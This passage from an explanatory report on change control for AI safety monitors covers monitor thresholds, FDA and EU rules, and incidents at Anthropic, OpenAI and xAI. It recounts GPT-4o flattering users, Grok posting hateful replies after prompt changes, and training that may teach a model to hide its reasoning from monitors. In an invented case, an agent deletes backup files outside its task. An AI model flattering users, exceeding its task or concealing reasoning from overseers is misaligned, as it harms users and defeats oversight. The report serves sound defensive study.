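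If verification fails, the team rolls the change back. Participants in the FCA's workshops stressed the need for comprehensive, well-tested rollback plans. Rolling back CR-047 would take more than restoring 0.70, which would bring back the overload and reduce the expected catch to 6.5. The company would also have to add readers or cut the agent's work to about 7,000 actions a day, the volume at which 150 readings would cover every alert.

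### Emergency changes

If the agent begins deleting files, someone has to act within minutes, which leaves no time for the usual request, testing and approval. NIST's change control covers unscheduled changes, and Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control* preserves an older wording that explicitly includes emergency changes. Tarleton State University's version, *CM-3*, says the process should cover how staff identify and deploy emergency changes. An organisation still has to decide who may act alone and how soon the full review follows.

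A reasonable rule for the invented company would let the engineer on duty stop the agent or restore an earlier approved baseline without asking anyone. The engineer would tell the head of safety at once and file an ordinary change request within two working days. Any temporary setting would expire after those two days unless someone had approved it, so that it couldn't become permanent by default. The rule shouldn't let an engineer invent a new setting, even one that looks stricter. Dropping the threshold to 0.60, for example, would lengthen a queue that staff already can't finish.

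The FCA's review covers more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019, including over 33,000 emergency changes. About 1.5% of the emergency changes caused a new incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. This doesn't prove that skipping steps is harmless because, as the FCA points out, staff may not have opened a new incident when one was already open for the problem they were fixing. At some firms, almost 20% of changes were emergencies. Such a high share could be due to old and fragile systems, which the FCA found were associated with emergency changes, or to staff having learned that the emergency route is quicker. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a software delivery research group, recommends making the normal process fast and reliable enough to use in emergencies too.

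### Changes made by a model supplier

The closest evidence on how often suppliers' changes cause trouble comes from finance. Most firms in the FCA's review did not track changes at their suppliers, and said that suppliers often failed to announce them. In 2019, 18% of the incidents that firms reported to the FCA occurred at third parties, and 22% of those resulted from a change at the third party, which is about 4% of all reported incidents. The rate could be very different for companies that depend on a supplier's AI model.

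NASA requires projects to test purchased and reused components to the same level as software they write themselves. By the same logic, the invented company should file a change request whenever the supplier of its scoring model releases a new version, because the approval of 0.80 was based on the old model's scores.

The company should freeze the model's version where the supplier allows it, and negotiate a contract that gives it notice of changes and time to test them. It can also run the same 200 harmful actions through the monitor every day. If the number scoring at least 0.80 drops from 150 to 120, someone needs to investigate, whatever the supplier has announced. Like the original test, this check can't show whether the monitor catches harmful deletions, because the set contains none. Rollback is also less certain than for the company's own settings, because customers can't return to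 an old version once the supplier withdraws it. They need another plan, such as suspending the agent until they have tested the replacement.

### What approval costs

The most obvious drawback of requiring approval is delay, which can itself reduce safety. CR-047 waited a week for approval. During that week staff caught about 6.5 harmful actions a day, when they could have caught 15 with the new threshold, so about 60 harmful actions went unread. Under NASA's guidance, analysts should weigh the risk of making a change against the risk of not making it.

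Review can also create false confidence if it becomes rubber-stamping. Many firms send major changes to a change advisory board, a group that reviews and authorises proposals. The FCA found that these boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some rejected none in 2019. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviews are lax, because requesters may fix or withdraw weak proposals before the board meets. But a board that has never rejected a change gives little evidence that it would. NASA's handbook reports that boards in US military software programmes were often overly cumbersome and still failed to assess the effects of a change before authorising it.

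Heavy review also tempts people to split a change into pieces too small to require it. Suppose the invented company lets a colleague approve any threshold change of 0.02 or less. An engineer could then raise the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 in five steps, each reducing the number of harmful actions flagged by an average of 0.6 a day. No step would look serious, and nobody would examine the total effect. The company can prevent this by measuring every change against the last fully reviewed value instead of the most recent one.

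Releasing a change in small steps is a good idea as long as the team assesses the whole change first. Firms in the FCA's review that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems with their changes.

### Do approval boards make software more reliable?

Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Jessie Frazelle studied formal approval of software changes in DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), part of a series that had gathered data from over 31,000 professionals in six years. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers at delivering software if a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board, had to approve significant changes. The researchers found no evidence that more formal approval went with fewer failed changes. Their data supported the explanation that extra approvals slow a team down, so it saves up its changes into larger batches, which carry more risk.

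Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. *Accelerate*, as quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, found no correlation between external approval and the rate of failed changes in data from 2014 to 2017, although Forsgren and Humble co-wrote that book too. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that sending every change to a board had no correlation with availability or failure rates. These findings are not evidence against change control in general. Forrester also found that effective change management was strongly correlated with better availability, and in the FCA's sample of 23 firms, those that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents from changes.

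The DORA result is weaker than the figure of 2.6 suggests. It is a correlation from survey answers, and the causation may run partly the other way, since DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong. DORA also includes speed in its measure of performance, so a process that makes people wait will lower the score almost by definition. The finding about failed changes avoids that problem, but a failure rate counts a brief outage and an irrecoverable loss of data as one failure each.

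DORA's recommended alternative is to replace outside approval with review by colleagues, and to rely on automated tests and monitoring to detect bad changes quickly. This fits safety controls less well than ordinary software, because quick detection is least dependable when the change is to the monitoring itself. Monitoring will detect a website outage within minutes, but a faulty change that makes a monitor miss deletions reduces the number of alerts and makes the system look healthier.

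Even so, DORA says that someone other than the engineer who made a change should approve it, though a colleague's review can satisfy this rule. It recommends that teams flag high-risk changes for extra scrutiny and that senior people still decide on trade-offs between speed and risk. It also criticises organisations for treating all changes equally, because reviewers then have too little time for the ones that need concentration. For the invented company, this supports colleague review for most edits and a decision by the head of safety for the few like CR-047. It also supports giving her a reviewer who understands the monitor well enough to ask what was missing from the test set, since a larger committee might not include such a person.

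## When does a change call for a new safety assessment?

The head of safety at the invented company approved a threshold of 0.80 based on tests of one version of the scoring model, one set of agent permissions and one daily volume of alerts. Every safety assessment is similarly limited to the system as it was tested, but AI systems keep changing. Repeating the whole assessment after every edit would leave a company little time for other work, but without any reassessment the company would soon be relying on an outdated description of its system.

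Makers of medical devices already face this problem. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2025) points out that traditional validation assumes a system will not change after approval. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (2026), an update in the EU can trigger a new assessment, and the cost often leads manufacturers to sell devices with a static AI model. But freezing a model also carries risks, because it gradually loses accuracy as patients, clinical practice and measuring equipment change.

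### Approving changes in advance

US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules normally require a new submission before a manufacturer makes a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". Since December 2022, US law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes, and how it will test them, when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

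The FDA finalised its advice on such plans for AI devices in December 2024, and the current edition is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description also covers how often updates will happen, whether software or a person will make them, and whether every device will get the same update.
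- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. It sets the pass criteria in advance. If a change fails them and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and leave the change out.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the unmodified device. It also covers how one change affects another, and the cumulative effect of making them all.

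Although the advice is not binding, an authorised plan is, and a manufacturer that departs from its plan generally can't lawfully sell the device across state lines. The FDA also expects most changes to the plan itself to need a new submission, which stops a manufacturer from widening its own permission.

### One change inside a plan and one outside

Fibresolve, a program from the US company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Under its authorised plan, the company built version 2, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The program uses version 1 when those details are missing.

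Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan allowed version 2 to score at most 10 percentage points lower than version 1 on sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the program identified, and on specificity, the share without it whom the program correctly cleared. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, or from 34 patients to 37, and specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so version 2 passed easily.

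The interval includes zero, so the result doesn't establish that version 2 is better. IMVARIA's own staff were also among the researchers. The 10-point margin was generous, because a program whose sensitivity fell from 41% to 31% would miss about a quarter of the patients it used to find.

The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with hypothetical intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. A retrained model that meets both conditions needs no new submission. In a second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this improvement, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

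A change on the list can still fall outside the plan. In another FDA example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. This change also needs a new submission.

The invented company could write a similar plan for its monitor. The plan would cover retraining the scoring model if at least 140 of the 200 known harmful actions still scored 0.80 or above. It would not cover letting the agent send emails, however well the monitor did on that test, because none of the 200 actions involves email.

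These plans work only for changes that someone can foresee, which *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* identifies as a serious limit for innovative AI. Their practical value was also uncertain at first. In late 2024, Medtech Insight's article *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* counted about three dozen authorised devices with plans, including an Apple Watch feature that detects irregular heart rhythms. Joshua Oyster, a lawyer interviewed for the article, doubted that a company would save time if it first had to consult the FDA about what to put in the plan.

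### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification" (Article 43(4)). Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by defining a change in advance and including it in the technical documentation.

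*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give about planned changes. "We will retrain the model periodically" and a full FDA-style protocol both describe changes in advance, but only the protocol would let an assessor judge whether the updated system will be safe. The paper treats the FDA's plan as the most developed example of how to fill this gap.

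Providers have some time to work this out. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

### What triggers a new report on a frontier model

Unlike the maker of a lung-scan program, the developer of a general-purpose model can't list the model's future uses. The rules for the most capable models therefore rely more on the developer noticing when its earlier judgement no longer holds. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets two sets of these rules, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53.

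Under the Code, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's duties, OpenAI updates its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the model's risks. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report. It considers an update unnecessary if any of these applies:

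- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- The company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under an appendix to the Code.

Because unchanged capabilities are exempt, the six-monthly decision wouldn't prompt an update if a developer loosened the monitoring around an unchanged model. Someone would have to recognise that the looser monitoring had undermined the original judgement, and the person best placed to recognise this might have just argued that the change was harmless.

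According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when or before it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Every developer must include items such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to make contact, which identify the model more than they assess it. OpenAI also uses the report to document the results of its risk assessments. SB 53 also requires large developers to review their overall safety frameworks at least once a year and update them within 30 days of a material change.

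OpenAI's framework includes rules for changing it. Several senior staff and the company's Safety Advisory Group can propose an update, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material updates to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It then publishes the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days of the update. At least every 12 months, OpenAI assesses the whole framework, taking into account new capabilities, new safeguards and incidents elsewhere in the industry.

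This is much weaker than the FDA's control over changes to a plan. The FDA must authorise a new plan before the manufacturer uses it, whereas OpenAI may change its framework first and explain the change publicly up to 30 days later. The boards receive updates "for oversight", but it is unclear whether they can block them. The public changelog is still valuable because outsiders can compare the old and new rules and challenge the reasons for the change.

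### Safety cases that name their own limits

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. UK regulators formally introduced the method for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The paper criticises recent frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case during design and revise it until they retire the system.

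A safety case sets out what its conclusion depends on, so its writers can also name the conditions that would void it. OpenAI has adopted part of this idea. When it accepts a model's risks, it documents its justification and "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". ADR-012's "Reopen if" line is a simple version of this.

Suppose the invented company claims that a person sees about three in four of the agent's harmful actions. The safety case could look like this:

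| The claim depends on | Evidence when the company approved 0.80 | The case is void if |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags about 75% of harmful actions | 150 of 200 known harmful actions scored 0.80 or above | Fewer than 140 do so in the daily test |
| Staff read every alert | About 115 alerts a day, with time to read 150 | Alerts exceed 150 on two consecutive days |
| The test actions resemble the agent's real ones | None | The agent can cause a kind of harm that the test set lacks |
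| The scoring model is the one the company tested | The supplier's version number | The version changes |

Checking the row on test actions would have revealed the missing file deletions, since the case was already void on the day of approval. The row on alerts covers a change that nobody makes deliberately. If customers gave the agent about 30% more work, the monitor would raise about 150 alerts a day, and above that number some would go unread.

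The company should also decide in advance what happens when a condition is met. It could stop the agent or return to an earlier, assessed version until it completes a new assessment. Without such a rule, staff will have to decide whether to interrupt a profitable service when doing so is most inconvenient.

Some AI safety researchers distrust safety cases altogether. Ryan Greenblatt, whose objection Feakins and colleagues discuss, argues that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that he is objecting to what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Naming the conditions that would void a safety case helps guard against this, because the writers commit to which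 results would prove them wrong. But they can name only the conditions they think of, and these help only if someone keeps measuring them.

### Small changes that add up

All these rules depend on a threshold, described as "significant", "substantial" or "material". A developer could make many changes that each fall below the threshold and end up with a system that nobody has assessed. This can happen even when nobody is trying to avoid review, if several teams make reasonable changes without knowing about each other's.

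Suppose the invented company requires a new assessment for any change that would let two or more extra harmful actions a day go unseen. At present the agent takes 20 harmful actions a day and a person sees 15, so five go unseen. Three teams then make changes:

- A new system prompt raises the number of harmful actions from 20 to 22. By itself, this adds 0.5 unseen actions a day.
- A new scoring model flags 70% of harmful actions instead of 75%, which by itself adds 1.0.
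- A staffing cut means that people read only 90% of alerts, which by itself adds 1.5.

No single change reaches the limit of two, but together they leave 22 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 13.9, harmful actions seen and about 8.1 unseen, an increase of more than 60%. This is slightly more than the sum of their separate effects, because the extra harmful actions caused by the new prompt are also checked by a weaker monitor and fewer readers.

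The best way to handle a series of small changes, as with a threshold raised in small steps, is to measure the total change from the last assessed version. The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each modified device with both the original device and the most recent version. Comparing it with the most recent version helps identify which update caused a problem, and comparing it with the original reveals gradual decline.

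Comparing each update with the original matters because small losses can add up. Suppose three successive updates to Fibresolve each reduced its sensitivity by four points, from 41% to 37%, 33% and 29%, and each measurement was uncertain by about five points. Every update would pass a 10-point margin against the version just before it, because the worst plausible loss would be about nine points. Against the original, the second update would already fail, with a worst plausible loss of about 13 points.

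Even this comparison could allow a slow decline in safety over a series of approvals, because each new assessment can create a new starting point. Many US devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, where a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA clears a modified device in a later submission, that device can serve as the standard for comparison.

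A fixed minimum prevents this. Fibresolve's sensitivity had to be above 30% and its specificity above 80%, whichever version the company compared it with. The invented company could require that a person see at least 14 of every 20 harmful actions. The combined changes would fail that test, since 13.9 out of 22 is about 12.6 out of 20.

To measure from the last assessed version, the company has to keep that version working, or at least store its results on a fixed set of tests, because a supplier may withdraw an old model. Tests can't reveal changes in behaviour that they don't cover, so the company should also limit how long it can go, or how many safety-relevant changes it can make, before it does a full assessment regardless of the test results.

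## How did faulty changes get past review at AI companies?

The invented CR-047 passed every stage of review, but its tests contained no file deletions, so the change may have stopped people from seeing deletions. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have made comparable mistakes, and each has publicly explained how a change made a product behave badly. They wrote these accounts under public scrutiny, so they had an incentive to blame the most forgivable cause. But the accounts contain dates, test results and admissions that no outsider could have supplied.

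### Claude Code: three faults that looked like one decline

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become forgetful, erratic and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes in the software around the model, whose weights had not changed.

The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model thinks before it answers, and at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Internal tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. It explained the change to users inside the product. When users complained, the company first made the setting easier to find,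 but most people stayed on the default, and it reversed the change on 7 April.

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new message, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. A cache, or temporary store, makes this cheaper while the user is active, but it expires after a period of inactivity. On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, to make them cheaper and faster to resume. The software should have done this once per idle period, but it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every later turn. As the agent worked, it lost more of the record of its reasons, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

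This code got through several human and automated reviews, tests of individual parts, tests of the whole product and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault appeared only in resumed sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April, after 15 days. Resuming sessions was routine for some customers. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's account, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) counted 11 idle sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

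The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, staff ran broader evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April. Anthropic gave no margin of error for the 3%, so chance may explain part of it, but shorter answers were hardly worth risking a loss of quality.

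These changes affected different people at different times. From 26 March to 7 April, a user who kept the default effort and took long breaks had two problems at once, while a colleague who had chosen high effort and never took a break had neither. After 7 April, the first user's resumed sessions still had memory problems, so the return to high effort would have seemed not to work. Nearly a week then passed without any of the three faults before the length limit took effect. An average over all users would have shown a mild, uneven decline with no clear start.

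Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Users had better evidence in their own logs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching before it acted towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in her analysis, but the symptoms the two describe match closely.

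Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the line-by-line ablations. More of its staff will use the exact version customers use. Any change that could reduce the model's intelligence will get a waiting period, wider tests and a gradual release. The company also tried its automated code reviewer on the faulty caching code. Given all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7, but not when it ran on the older Opus 4.6. The result is encouraging, although the people who set up the test already knew the code had a bug.

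Some users also objected that Anthropic had changed the system prompt without telling them. InfoQ cites a Reddit user's claim that the length instructions remained in the prompt after 20 April. One user's report is weak evidence, but anyone could check it if Anthropic published each version of the prompt with its date.

This was a failure of quality, and Anthropic reported no injury or security breach, but the same mechanism could disable a safeguard. Suppose the invented company's monitor scores each action using the earlier ones as context, and a similar bug makes it discard all but the latest. If an agent copies a password and sends it to a stranger several steps later, both actions might get low scores. This bug would be harder to notice than the one in the coding agent, because programmers can see when their agent becomes forgetful but have no sign that an alert is missing.

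### GPT-4o: good test results and uneasy testers

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that such behaviour can endanger people's mental health. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

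The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight given to approval, the total reward is 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w for the honest answer and 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w for the flattering one.

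| Share of reward from approval (w) | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Honesty |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | Honesty |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 | Flattery |

Training teaches the model to flatter once w passes 2/7, or about 0.29. If two teams each add 0.2 to w, either change is harmless alone, but together they exceed that threshold. OpenAI tested its adjustments separately, and each looked beneficial.

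OpenAI also evaluated the combined model before release, so the order of testing doesn't fully explain the failure. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Those that could block a release on safety grounds dealt mainly with malicious users. The small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. However, such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had just added to training. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on these ratings, so the result was much weaker evidence than it looked.

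Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The update had good results, and OpenAI released it despite the testers' impressions. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The release began on 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in use for about five days.

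Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to offer an optional early trial of some updates. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and promised to explain even small updates from then on.

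### Grok: an edit without approval and instructions nobody meant to use

xAI's chatbot Grok replies publicly to posts on the social network X. It had a warning in February 2025, when an employee added an instruction to its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's prompts were open to inspection, so users found the line and the company removed it. According to Fortune (2025), the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and said that the system was working as it should. Openness did work. But if one employee could make such a change unnoticed by colleagues, blaming that employee's background left the weakness in place.

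On 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt again, instructing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI investigated, reversed the edit and published an explanation on 15 May. It admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports.

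xAI announced three remedies, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed. Only the second would prevent an unapproved edit. The others would help people notice one sooner.

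Two months later, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that ran before Grok received a post. The update unexpectedly added old, abandoned instructions. Grok then produced antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

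xAI used ablation to identify the lines responsible. One told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like an engaging human. An instruction to match someone's tone sounds harmless, but in a thread full of hate speech it led Grok to join in. A reviewer who read each line alone could easily have approved it.

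It isn't clear which checks this update passed. xAI said that it normally tests changes to Grok before release, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, but didn't say whether those tests covered the new code. It is also unclear who noticed the problem first. In an earlier statement, quoted by CBS News, xAI said it had acted after "being made aware of the content" and credited X's users with helping it to find problems quickly. In the later statement, it said it had observed the responses on the morning of 8 July.

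The cause is also less certain than xAI's explanation suggests. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact reported that xAI had changed Grok's public prompt over the preceding holiday weekend to say that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI blamed only the old instructions, and gave no figures from its experiments from which outsiders could judge how much the public prompt contributed.

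xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the surrounding system, published the new prompt and said it had added monitoring and pre-release checks. It kept up the practice of publishing changes. A week later, it posted prompt edits on GitHub after the newer Grok 4 model, when people asked for its surname, searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, as Willison (2025) noted.

A published prompt may not show everything the model receives, because code can add instructions after loading the prompt from the public file. The baseline for a system prompt should therefore be the complete text that reaches the model. Engineers can check the live system by capturing that text and comparing it with the approved version.

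### Training rewards that depended on the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can give a monitor evidence that may be missing from the final action. For example, OpenAI found that a monitor that could read a model's reasoning was very successful at flagging attempts to cheat on programming tests.

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence only if the model has no incentive to hide its intentions there. Suppose a model writes "I'll fake the test result" and then does so. If the code that calculates the reward has access to the reasoning, it may give that attempt a low score. Training might then make the model less likely to cheat, or only less likely to write down that it is cheating. In the second case, a monitor would find fewer suspicious statements and the model would look safer, even though its behavior had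 not improved.

Anthropic has aimed to avoid training on its models' chain of thought. In a clarification added in December 2025 to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report published with the model, Anthropic (2025) stated that it had continued to refrain from such training. In its later risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of the episodes, or practice attempts, in reinforcement learning. The affected tasks involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

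Anthropic had checked its training tasks beforehand for ways to earn a reward by cheating and for mismatches between instructions and rewards. Those checks found many problems but did not catch this one before it had affected three models. The company doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but considers it plausible that Mythos Preview became somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing its thoughts down.

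The AI safety organisation Redwood Research thinks better procedures would have found the fault with little effort. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, it suggests that someone read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random examples include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. Even 36 examples would give a 95% chance of including at least one. Whoever read the examples would still have to know that the reasoning shouldn't be there, and a representative sample may not exist until training has begun.

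Redwood Research also proposes an automatic test. Engineers would alter the reasoning in a recorded episode, leave everything else unchanged and calculate the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the code must be using the reasoning. This test is attractive because nobody has to read the code for each task.

Redwood Research estimates that a reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, but says it is speculating about how Anthropic works. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely heavily on the model's reasoning being readable, so the error did limited damage to the company's safety argument for this model. The danger is greater if a company later relies on monitoring a model's reasoning and doesn't know that training has taught the model what not to write.

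### Different failures need different remedies

The table gives a judgement on whether a full change request, like the one described earlier, would have stopped each change.

| Change | Time in use | Weak point in the review | Would a change request have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's lower reasoning effort | 34 days | Anthropic knew the cost and accepted it | Probably not |
| Claude Code's caching bug | 15 days | The tests missed resumed sessions as customers used them | Probably not |
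| Claude Code's length limit | 4 days | The evaluations were too narrow | Probably, if it required the broader set |
| GPT-4o update | About 5 days | No test for sycophancy, and OpenAI overruled its testers' unease | Possibly, if the approver had to investigate the unease |
| Grok's prompt edit in May | About a day | Someone bypassed the review | Not without software to enforce it |
| Grok's code update in July | 16 hours | Unclear, but nobody caught the added instructions | Possibly, if someone compared the complete prompts |
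| Anthropic's reward error | Training of three models | The checks looked for other faults | Probably not |

These judgements were made with hindsight, and they rest on a biased sample. Companies seldom publish the bad changes that their reviews stopped, so the cases can't show how often review works.

A better form won't stop someone from bypassing approval, because that person won't fill it in. xAI already had a review process in May. It needed software that prevents a prompt from running without a recorded approval, like the blocking tools that NIST describes.

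More approvers wouldn't have helped much with the length limit or GPT-4o, because they would have read the same favourable results. The remedy is for someone to list the ways the change could do harm and identify those that no test would detect. An obvious risk is that a rule shortening answers makes the model leave out work it needs to do, or that a reward based on users' approval makes it flatter them. Broader tests take time, but Anthropic already had an evaluation that could detect the effect of the length limit and ran it only after release.

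Warnings from testers are harder to handle. If any vague doubt could block a release, a company might never release anything. OpenAI also didn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. A sensible compromise is for a doubt to trigger a specific investigation and a written answer from the approver. With GPT-4o, staff could have given the old and new models the same user messages describing reckless plans and compared how often each model encouraged the plans. The result might have been harder for the approver to dismiss than testers' remarks that the model felt "slightly off".

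A change request could have shortened the search for a fault's cause even where it would not have stopped the fault. A dated list of every change to Claude Code, with the users and sessions each one affected, would have let investigators sort the complaints by date, effort setting and idle time. The list would also have kept the original reason for each change. This matters because some users suspected that Anthropic deleted Claude's old reasoning to save money and used speed as an excuse.

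How long each fault lasted depended heavily on how visible it was. Grok's offensive replies appeared in public, and xAI ended each episode within about a day. Claude Code's faults were easy to mistake for normal variation, and two of them lasted for weeks. No user could have seen the reward error, which affected three models. Users couldn't see a fault in a safety monitor either, which is a strong reason to run the daily test on known harmful actions.

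## What belongs in a good safety incident report?

In the continuing invented example, the tests for CR-047 had not included file deletions, and this omission led to an incident on 27 May 2026, nine days after the head of safety approved the change. A customer had told the coding agent to repair a failing build, the process that turns source code into a working program. The disk was full, so the agent deleted 1,140 backup files from a folder outside its task to make room. The monitor scored the deletion 0.74, which would have triggered an alert under the old threshold of 0.70 but not under the new one of 0.80. An engineer noticed the missing files six hours later, and the customer lost no data because there was a second copy.

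The company's record of this event is IR-009. Its value depends partly on what staff did before anyone began to write the final version.

### From detection to closure

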